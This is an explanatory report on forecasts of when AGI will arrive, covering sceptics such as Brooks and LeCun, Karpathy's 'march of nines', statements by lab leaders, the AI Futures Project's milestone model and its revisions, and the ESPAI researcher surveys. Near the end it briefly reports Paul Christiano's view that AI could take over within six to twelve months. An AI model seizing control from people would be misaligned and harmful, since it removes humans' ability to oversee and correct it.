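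A reader objected in a comment on Brooks's August essay that these cycles may be getting shorter, perhaps ten years now instead of twenty to fifty. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which everyone in his examples had made, and that the reader wanted to live at a special moment. The first point is a fair warning about base rates, but the second is about the reader's motives and doesn't address whether the cycles are getting shorter.

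This time might be different because AI systems could do the research, which people did in all of Brooks's examples. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also expects AI to change the economy slowly, but he allows for this exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says his view of AI as a "normal technology" is correct unless there is a discontinuity, for example from recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems. Even then, he thinks nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

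Brooks also expects several promising replacements for today's neural networks by 2036, but no clear winner. Current networks consist of billions of simple units based on a 1960 model of the neuron, which he calls extraordinarily primitive. Training them costs billions of dollars, so there is a lot of money to be made by replacing them. The lack of a clear winner would delay AGI beyond 2036 only if current networks can't get there, and his evidence that they can't is weaker. He says a language model gives something that sounds like an answer but may not be accurate. When he first used ChatGPT, to adapt a compiler to a new Apple chip, it invented library functions with plausible names and apologised when he asked for the documentation. He accepts that coding assistants have improved greatly since then, and credits this to specialisation and to controls built around the models.

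### A decade or more

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and later head of AI at Tesla, became the best-known advocate of a medium-length timeline in October 2025. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he objected to people calling 2025 the year of agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer, and said he expected a decade of agents instead. His timeline was about 170 years shorter than Brooks's, but, as Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune, he described it as five to ten times more pessimistic than the talk at San Francisco parties.

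Karpathy judged agents against the standard of an employee or intern you would choose to hire. He said they didn't meet it because "they just don't work". In his view, they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer properly and couldn't learn on the job, since a user couldn't tell them something once and expect them to remember it.

Patel suggested numbers that help explain the memory problem. A version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion adjustable weights learned from 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), so its weights have room for only about 0.07 bits per token. When the same model reads a prompt, it holds about 320 kilobytes per token in working memory, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared what is in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and what is in the prompt to a person's working memory. So a model does much better with the relevant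 chapter in its prompt, but it starts the next job without that chapter, whereas an intern would remember some of it.

Patel asked why this should take ten years and not one or fifty. Karpathy said his estimate was an intuition, based on about 15 years of watching predictions in the field. The problems seemed solvable but difficult to him, and "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me." He had also seen researchers, including himself, attempt the finished product too early. At OpenAI he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It started with no knowledge of language and pressed keys more or less at random, so it hardly ever earned a reward to learn from. Agents became practical only after other researchers had built language models to base them on.

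He gave a more definite argument in the same interview, which a commenter quotes in the forum thread *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*. Karpathy calls it the "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has achieved the first nine. Going to 99% takes as much work again, and so does each further nine. The extra nines matter because long tasks have many steps. Suppose that one failed step ruins the whole task and that failures are independent:

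| Success at each step | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Chance of finishing 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | Almost none |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 98% |

Karpathy's team at Tesla took about five years to add two or three nines of reliability, or 20 to 30 months for each. At that speed, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would need about seven to ten years to reach 99.999%. This is close to Karpathy's estimate of a decade, though he didn't derive it this way. The calculation depends on how fast people work and how many nines a job requires. A car needs many because one mistake can kill someone, but a programmer can use an agent that is wrong fairly often, as long as she checks its code before anyone runs it.

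That may be partly why Karpathy changed his mind about programming so quickly. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that in November 2025 he still wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents. In December the proportions flipped. He said the agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence", although they still made conceptual errors like those of a hasty junior developer, and he advised watching them "like a hawk". By February, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, an agent had built him a video-analysis dashboard in 30 minutes, a job that would have taken a weekend three months earlier. In May he joined Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he would help start a team that uses Claude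 to speed up research on training Claude's successors.

Karpathy changed his mind about coding but didn't give a new date for AGI. He had expected agents to need about a decade of work, yet in his own profession they became good enough within about two months. Either programming was unusually easy for them, or he also underestimated how soon they would be able to do other work. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, counts this among the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting, framing it as how much harder messy real-world work is than the clean, well-defined tasks on which models have improved so fast.

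Karpathy also told Patel that AGI would blend into the 2% economic growth of the past two and a half centuries. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a long reply on the forum LessWrong, calls this claim indefensible because it amounts in part to denying that the machine would be AGI. If a company could buy a worker as good as a human and copy it at will, continued 2% growth would need an explanation. This dispute is about the effects of AGI, though, so someone could agree with the reply and still expect AGI to take ten years.

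Someone whose median is more than a decade away can still see a substantial chance of drastic change much sooner. In a debate published in November 2026, the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median year for full automation. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil also saw about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, put that chance above 50%. The two agreed that the gap wasn't huge and that society needs a plan in either case.

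### The wrong route

The objections to language models differ in what they say is missing.

Yann LeCun says today's AI lacks an understanding of the physical world. In early 2025, he said that scaling up language models, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power, would not be enough to produce human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). In his talks he often compares a model with a child. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If her eyes send her brain about two megabytes a second, she has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. From this she has learned that unsupported objects fall and that a cup can hide a ball, much of which people don't write down. LeCun wants machines to learn a "world model", which predicts in outline what will happen after each possible action, so that the machine can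 compare plans before it acts. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds such systems.

LeCun also argues that errors accumulate. A language model writes one token at a time, and if each has a small independent chance of sending the answer off course, a long answer will almost certainly go wrong. With a chance of 1 in 1,000 per token, only 37% of thousand-token answers would stay on course. This is the same calculation as for Karpathy's nines, and it has the same weakness of assuming that a mistake is permanent. Patel observes that models seem most intelligent when they notice they have gone wrong and back up. Karpathy's remark that transformers can learn from audio and video as well as text also weakens the comparison with the child, because developers can train a model on video without abandoning the design. LeCun would answer that predicting every detail of a video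 is wasteful, and that the outline is what matters.

In October 2024 he wrote on X that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, which is much sooner than one might expect from his criticism.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has made a different criticism since around 2000. He says neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data but fail unpredictably on others, which makes them unreliable where users can't check them against past experience. A person who learns a rule, such as how to carry digits in addition, can apply it to numbers of any length. Marcus thinks machines need explicit symbols and rules to do this, combined with neural networks. Language models can already call on calculators and formal reasoning programs, so developers may be building his hybrid by adding tools to the systems he criticises. Whether that would satisfy him depends on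 how much of the reasoning the tools do. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not exist by the end of 2029, which he could win even if AGI arrived in 2031.

François Chollet, the software engineer who created the programming library Keras, objects to how people measure intelligence. In 2019 he defined it as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. By that definition, a program that plays chess brilliantly after millions of games may be less intelligent than a child who plays passably after ten, because the program's skill comes from large amounts of data. He designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which each puzzle has its own rule and the solver sees only a few examples. Ng's multi-day work trial follows a similar idea. Chollet is another sceptic of scaling who doesn't expect a long wait for AGI.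 In 2025 he cut his estimate from about ten years to about five.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks current AI lacks the ability to learn from experience. A reinforcement learning system takes an action and adjusts based on the result. A language model is trained mainly to predict what a person would write next, so during that training it never acts on the world or gets feedback on whether its action worked. Roytburg reports that Sutton has called language models a dead end. Sutton would prefer one general method that learns everything from its own experience, as he believes animals do.

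Karpathy replied that animals don't start from nothing. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of being born, so evolution must have built in most of that ability. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can train a network on the internet, which he calls a "crappy evolution", and then let it learn by trial and error. He says they are building ghosts, not animals. Patel objected on Sutton's behalf that human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to describe every connection in a brain, so evolution must mostly supply a way of learning, whereas a language model receives the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly accepted this. He thinks the training supplies both, and that models might improve if researchers could remove much of the memorised knowledge and keep the problem-solving ability.

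If he is right, Sutton's learner can be built from a language model, and language models are a first step towards it rather than a dead end. Karpathy's failed web agent also supports his view, since it tried to learn from experience without starting from a language model. But it was only one attempt with early methods, and it doesn't prove that a better learner would also fail.

### What the AAAI survey asked

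Many researchers share the critics' doubts about scaling. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research and received 475 responses. Two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth of all respondents were students. 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

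That figure probably doesn't represent all 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% chose reasoning, 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world), and 36% chose *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another chapter of the report. People who chose the AGI questions may have had stronger views on AGI than those who skipped them.

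The question also covered all current approaches, not only language models, so the answers don't show which critic the respondents agreed with. The answers on reasoning are closer to Marcus's position, since about 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. The chapter on embodied AI is closer to LeCun's, since it says a system can't learn to act by passively reading text or watching video. But it also finds no intrinsic obstacle to robots with human-level abilities and suggests that researchers may already have some, or even most, of the building blocks.

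These answers don't give a date for AGI, because that also depends on how long the missing method will take to arrive. For example, two respondents might both tick "very unlikely" because they see a 10% chance that scaling is enough. They might also agree that if it is enough, AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2040. But if scaling isn't enough, the first sees a 70% chance that someone will find a new method and build AGI with it by 2040, while the second sees a 10% chance. Overall, the first gives AGI by 2040 a 72% chance (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7) and the second gives it 18%.

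The survey answer is evidence against forecasts that assume larger versions of the 2025 systems will be enough. But companies can pursue both scaling and new ideas, and it isn't obvious what counted as a "current approach" in early 2025. AAAI listed "large reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, among the research directions that might fix the weaknesses of language models. If such a model became AGI in 2030, respondents could disagree about whether scaling had worked or a new method had been needed.

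## Researchers and company leaders who expect a few years

Most AAAI respondents doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. Someone can share that doubt and still expect AGI within a few years if they think AI systems will soon do most AI research, including finding whatever current methods lack. The AI Futures Project, which made the 2027 forecast for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), has built a model of how this might happen and lets readers change its settings. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all publicly given short timelines.

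### Amodei, Hassabis and Altman

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 there would be a model able to do everything a human can, at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields. The editor of The Economist asked him at Davos in January 2026 whether he stood by this. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said the exact date was hard to know but he didn't think his forecast would turn out to be "that far off".

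Amodei expected companies to build models that are good at coding and AI research, then use them to build the next models faster. Some of his engineers had already stopped writing code themselves, and he thought a model might do most or all of a software engineer's job within six to twelve months. Making chips and training models would still take time. He could easily imagine this process taking a few years, but found it "very hard" to see how it could take longer. This forecast was looser than his first one, since a few years from January 2026 could mean 2029.

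Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, gives the company credit for making a prediction but puts the chance that it will come true at around 6%.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. At Davos he stood by his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. A Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), traces his later statements. In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years, in June he said three to five years, and in October he told The Wall Street Journal two to three years.

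Some of the change in Hassabis's forecast is due to time passing. Three to five years from June 2026 runs from mid-2029 to mid-2031, while two to three years from October 2026 runs from late 2028 to late 2029. The near end of his range moved about eight months earlier and the far end about twenty. Hunt (2026) notes in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* that it isn't clear what technical progress persuaded him.

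At Davos, Hassabis had said that "one or two missing ingredients" might be needed, because he thought it much harder for AI to come up with a new question or theory than to solve an existing problem. He has proposed an "Einstein test" for this ability. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a test in which the AI gets only the scientific knowledge that people had before 1901 and must derive Einstein's 1905 results, including special relativity, without hints. A system could do most office work and still fail this test, so a forecast of two to three years is bolder from Hassabis than from someone using LEAP's definition.

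*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had by April 2025 predicted AGI within five years. That October he wrote on X that OpenAI had an internal goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that it might totally fail to reach it. He gave no probability of meeting this target, and an automated AI researcher is closer to SAR than to AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it.

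Researchers and leaders at AI companies know things that outsiders don't, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead argue in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that these insiders' views should count for something. If nobody at the companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some insiders do expect it is evidence that it will happen. The evidence is weak, because people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to take those jobs. Lifland used to discount short timelines for a similar reason. In 2021 his median forecast for transformative AI was about 2060, and by April 2025 his median for AGI was 2031.

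### From a milestone to a date

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines several milestones. The earliest is the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), followed by Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's dates for AGI refer to TED-AI. The last milestone is superintelligence, which exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

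The forecasters then estimate how much "effective compute" AC will need. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a new method gets the same result with a third of the computing power, effective compute triples on the same hardware.

In the first version of the model, the forecasters estimated this from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. They extended the trend and guessed how long a horizon AC would require. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is now one of the forecasters, wrote in December 2025 that the required horizon might be as short as one month or as long as a hundred years. If horizons double every four months, models would reach the longer horizon about three and a half years after the shorter one. His median guess was a horizon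 of three years, which he cut to one year in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the same doubling time, that change alone brings AC forward by about six months.

The shape of the trend affects the forecast even more. The group thinks horizons will grow faster than exponentially, because AI should eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, and the horizon would then be infinite. When Kokotajlo tried a plain exponential in December and left his other settings alone, his forecast for AC moved back five years, to 2034. With a plain exponential and a faster doubling time of about four months, the forecast was 2030.

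The next step is to project when a company will have enough effective compute. In the model, growth in money, chips and staff can slow down, so the projected date is later than it would be if that growth continued at its past rate.

The forecast also assumes that AI will speed up AI research, which brings the predicted date closer. Automated coding makes experiments quicker to set up, but running them still takes computing power, so faster coding helps less and less. After that, progress depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Lifland's median guess is that a top researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as a median researcher. An AI that matches the top researcher's taste is called a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

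What happens after SAR depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of research speed takes six months. If each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, as in the model behind *AI 2027*, five doublings take about 17 months. If each takes 20% longer, which is the median case in the December model when taste is the only thing improving, five doublings take about 45 months. Doublings sped up in 38% of the December simulations, so the group thought an explosive takeoff quite possible but not the most likely outcome.

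The forecasters run the model many times with different settings, and the median date for a milestone is the date by which half the runs have reached it. Only some of the settings come from data, and they describe the rest as intuitive guesses.

### A forecast from three numbers

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) added two more ways to estimate what AC requires. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, uses "coding uplift", or how many times faster software engineers at the leading companies work because of AI. They also gave a simple version that readers can check by hand.

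An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help, so they subtract 1 and assume the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC, so the remainder has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

The other rows below change one number at a time.

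| Assumption | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | Early 2030 |
| Uplift of only 1.04 in August 2026 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift of 32 needed | September 2028 |

An uplift of 1.04 means AI makes engineers only 4% faster, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible figure. Even with that figure, AC arrives only two years later. A sceptic who thinks AC is decades away has to argue that the doubling will slow down or stop, not just that AI helps less than engineers think.

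The evidence for the doubling time is thin. In surveys of Anthropic staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. But the first figure is a median among selected heavy users of the company's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. The group lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo lengthened it again, to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but if they exaggerate by a constant amount, the growth rate is more reliable than the level.

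Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave nearly the same date for AC, and this made him a little more confident. But all three use the same projections of computing power and research staff, so an error in those projections could make them all wrong. The forecasters also chose the settings for each method. They tried not to look at the results first, but admit that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple version's output before choosing his uplift numbers.

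### How the dates moved

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a story about a company called OpenBrain that, in 2027, automates coding, then automates AI research, and reaches superintelligence. The group that wrote it thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were later. For example, a forecaster who gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 8% to 2030 and the rest to later years has 2027 as the most likely year but 2030 as the median. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by one of the scenario's co-authors, suggested that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

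Some news coverage missed this distinction when the group published longer timelines at the end of 2025. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists articles in The Guardian, The Independent and other outlets that compared the old most likely year with a new median. Several also attributed the forecast on the group's website to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by less than three years.

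| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI (TED-AI) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI (TED-AI) | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

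The dates became later in 2025 mainly because the group corrected its model, and only partly because of new evidence. With Lifland's median settings, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than AC, and the new one gave December 2031. The group attributes two of these five years to AI speeding up research less before coding is fully automated. The old model left out diminishing returns, so a permanent doubling of research speed would make software improve twice as fast permanently, however hard new ideas became to find. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and the computing power that experiments require added about another. Changes to other settings, mostly for time horizons, made up the rest.

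In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their timelines because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Lifland cut his estimate of the doubling time for horizons from 5.5 months to 4.5, and Kokotajlo cut his to 4. In August the group made smaller changes and decided that its dates would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Until then some of its forecasters had assumed this and others hadn't thought much about it, so the earlier dates aren't strictly comparable with the later ones.

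Kokotajlo's largest changes to his forecast came before any of these models. From single probabilities he gave at the time, the group estimates that his median forecast for AGI was about 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. By November 2020, he gave a 50% chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030.

### The long tails

Some of these forecasters also give some chance that advanced AI is decades away. In December 2025 Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. Lifland's model gave a 10% chance that AC would arrive after 2062, but he moved that date to 2085 to allow for mistakes he hadn't thought of. Superintelligence comes after AC in their model, so he must have given it at least a 10% chance of arriving after 2085 too.

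By August the forecasters had very different tails:

| Forecaster | 10% chance of AC by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are about two years apart, but their 90% dates are forty years apart. If AC hasn't arrived by 2031, Kokotajlo will be badly surprised, but Lifland won't be. Halstead's settings gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030, which he thought was too confident, so he lowered it to 60%.

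### The November 2026 forecast

In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. On 10 November, all the forecasters said SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They also gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone had raised progress to 1.7 times its historical rate.

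That is a much bigger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive. Progress also depends on computing power, so a company whose staff work 1.7 times as fast gets less than 1.7 times the progress.

The group then estimated when SAR would arrive in several ways.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
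| Extend the growth in uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date is the least convincing. The forecasters got it by discarding every simulated run in which AI was not yet speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of the runs reached that speed-up by November. The date therefore comes from combinations of settings that he had recently considered very unlikely, and those runs may have reached that speed-up for the wrong reasons. When the group also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, SAR came later. The other methods don't depend on this filter, and most of them also point to 2027. Most leave out further speed-up from automation, which would make SAR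 arrive sooner.

### Mistakes and objections

Lifland and colleagues say their model was wrong about 2026, but their analysis of why is preliminary and they reached no strong conclusion. One clue is that in December 2025 the group decided it had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated, and correcting this made its forecast dates about two years later. If METR is right, the speed-up came sooner than either version predicted. The old model was still wrong to assume no diminishing returns, but fixing that may have exposed another error that made the model underestimate the speed-up.

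The Chinese outlet 新智元 raises a different problem in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). It points out that a published curve supports the claim that Anthropic's models are improving faster, but that there is much less public evidence for how much of the speedup is due to AI, because METR's report redacts most of the relevant material. The 1.7-fold figure depends on both the speedup and AI's share of it. If AI were responsible for only 40% of the speedup, the same calculation would give about 1.4.

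Critics have also questioned how closely the group's measures track real work. Second Thoughts noted that the group's own estimate at the time put AI's boost to research at only 17% of what *AI 2027* had depicted for that date, and that the scenario's better overall score came mostly from measures such as benchmarks and data centre construction. A reply on the group's behalf noted that leading AI companies' revenue had since risen above the scenario's figure. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but a company can sell a lot of coding help before its models can choose which experiments to run.

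Others moved in the same direction after METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the group is right to shorten its timelines but that some people are overreacting. He gives SAR a somewhat less than 50% chance of arriving in 2027, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks that anyone who changed their mind this much in November should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing the same acceleration. His main caution is that a small error in estimating how quickly progress is accelerating can change the predicted date a lot.

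## What surveys of researchers show

Ng, Brooks, Amodei and Kokotajlo are well known partly for their views on timelines, but most AI researchers have never published a date, so surveys are the main way to find out what they expect. In surveys since 2023, median forecasts for human-level AI range from 2033 to 2116. Much of that range comes from whom the organisers asked and how they worded the question, but even people who answered the same question differed by more than a century.

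### Early polls

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists who worked in or near the field. Nearly all of them thought machines with adult human intelligence were at least 20 years away. They split about evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50.

Forty years later, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) ran an invitation-only poll for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine could do most jobs as well as a typical person, which is an easier standard than HLMI in ESPAI. The answer still depended on the group, with people from a conference on AGI giving 2040 and the most-cited AI researchers giving 2050.

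In 2016, Etzioni asked fellows of AAAI when they thought superintelligence would arrive, in a poll that Dafoe and Russell criticised. About two-thirds of the 80 who replied chose "more than 25 years" and a quarter chose "never". Someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 had to give the same answer as someone who expected it in 2500, so the poll can't show how long respondents thought it would take.

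Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, published a poll of about 300 specialists in 2017. The median estimate of the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of arriving was 2061 among AI researchers and 2065 among roboticists. Walsh also polled non-experts, whose median estimate was 2039.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts has run ESPAI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 edition. Its subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that the forecast dates moved earlier again. AI Impacts calls the 2024 edition the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents. The 2023 edition also gives the clearest view of how far researchers disagree, because Adamczewski analysed its raw answers.

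| Edition | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Much later than HLMI |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

(AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) originally gave 2059 for HLMI. The later comparison with 2023 implies 2060.)

Researchers' forecasts for HLMI hardly changed for six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by a separate team, surveyed 296 researchers in 2019, and those contacted for the first time also gave 2060. But the survey found large changes in forecasts for particular skills. Its respondents gave AI a 50% chance of writing a New York Times bestseller by 2034, whereas the 2016 respondents had said 2059. Researchers evidently thought that language was becoming easier for machines, but did not conclude that everything else was too.

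Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. AI Impacts reports that the date for automating AI researchers moved 25 years earlier, and the date for AI writing a bestseller moved up to about 2030. Some of the shift could come from new respondents, because in 2023 AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six venues instead of two. But it kept the questions almost identical, which makes the change between surveys easier to trust than the dates from any one survey.

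According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 survey team wrote to about 20,000 people, all those with findable contact details who had published in the previous year at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Most respondents received $50. Before the launch, the team had test respondents talk through the questions to check that people understood them as intended.

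Each of the 2,778 respondents saw only a randomly chosen set of the questions, so each question got far fewer than 2,778 answers. Some critics wrongly attributed the smaller counts to people skipping questions, but an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The question people skipped most often was how many years it would take to automate the occupation of AI researcher, and 90% of those who saw it answered.

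### How far apart the answers are

Half of the respondents who received timing questions were asked how many years it would take for the probability of AI arriving to reach a given level. The table shows their 2023 answers, from Adamczewski's tabulation. About a sixth of respondents gave a number at or below the one in the early column, and about a sixth gave a number at or above the one in the late column.

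| Years until a | Early answer (15th percentile) | Median | Late answer (85th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| 90% chance of HLMI | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| 90% chance of FAOL | 35 | 100 | 500 |

At least 15% of those who answered the FAOL question thought the chance of FAOL would not reach 50% for at least 200 years. A sizable minority of published AI researchers gave answers similar to Brooks's guess of 2200 for human-level AI, which is far later than company leaders forecast. At least another 15% thought the chance of FAOL would reach 50% within 20 years, or by about 2043.

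The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. A few respondents must have entered enormous numbers, possibly because the question asked for a year and they wanted to say "never". Reports of the raw answers therefore use the median.

Respondents are also split on FAOL, which can't be seen from a single middle figure. Adamczewski calculated how likely each respondent's answers made FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, and found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. Because the low cluster holds down the average, his reconstruction of the published curve, which averages everyone's probabilities, reaches 20% by 2051 but doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Answers about HLMI also vary a lot, but they don't form two clusters.

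Grace and colleagues point out that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. A researcher who has spent years on computer vision may never have thought about when a machine could do a plumber's job. So part of the spread could come from quick guesses about an unfamiliar question, which the survey can't separate from considered disagreement.

### Tasks or occupations

The best-known oddity in ESPAI is the 69-year gap between the 2047 date for tasks and the 2116 date for occupations. AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random, so the two groups of respondents were much alike, and the wording must account for most of the gap.

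Researchers may answer the two questions differently because some misread "feasible" as "adopted." They may also think of tasks in general when they read "every task," but of the hardest job they know, such as surgery or running a primary school, when they read "any occupation." Having to decide which task to do next probably doesn't make a job more than a collection of tasks, since deciding is itself something workers do, and a machine that could do every task should be able to do that too.

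The answers alone don't show which question better reflects what researchers believe. Adamczewski pooled the answers to both and got a median of 2073. He also found that people who quote the survey cite the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) far more often than the date for full automation of labor (FAOL). Readers who know the survey only from news stories have therefore probably seen the earlier date without learning that a similar question produced one about seventy years later.

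### Years or probabilities

The other wording effect is smaller but appears throughout the survey. Half of the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, as in the table above, while the other half gave probabilities for fixed years, such as the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. If people had settled views, the two methods would produce the same curve.

Researchers' forecasts depend on how the question is asked. In AI Impacts' autumn 2023 survey, people who had to name the year gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. People who had to name the probability gave a median chance of only 30% within 20 years, and their median reached 50% at 40 years. Counted from the survey date, the two groups reached 50% in about 2043 and about 2063. AI Impacts combines both groups, so its headline date of 2047 is partly a compromise between their answers.

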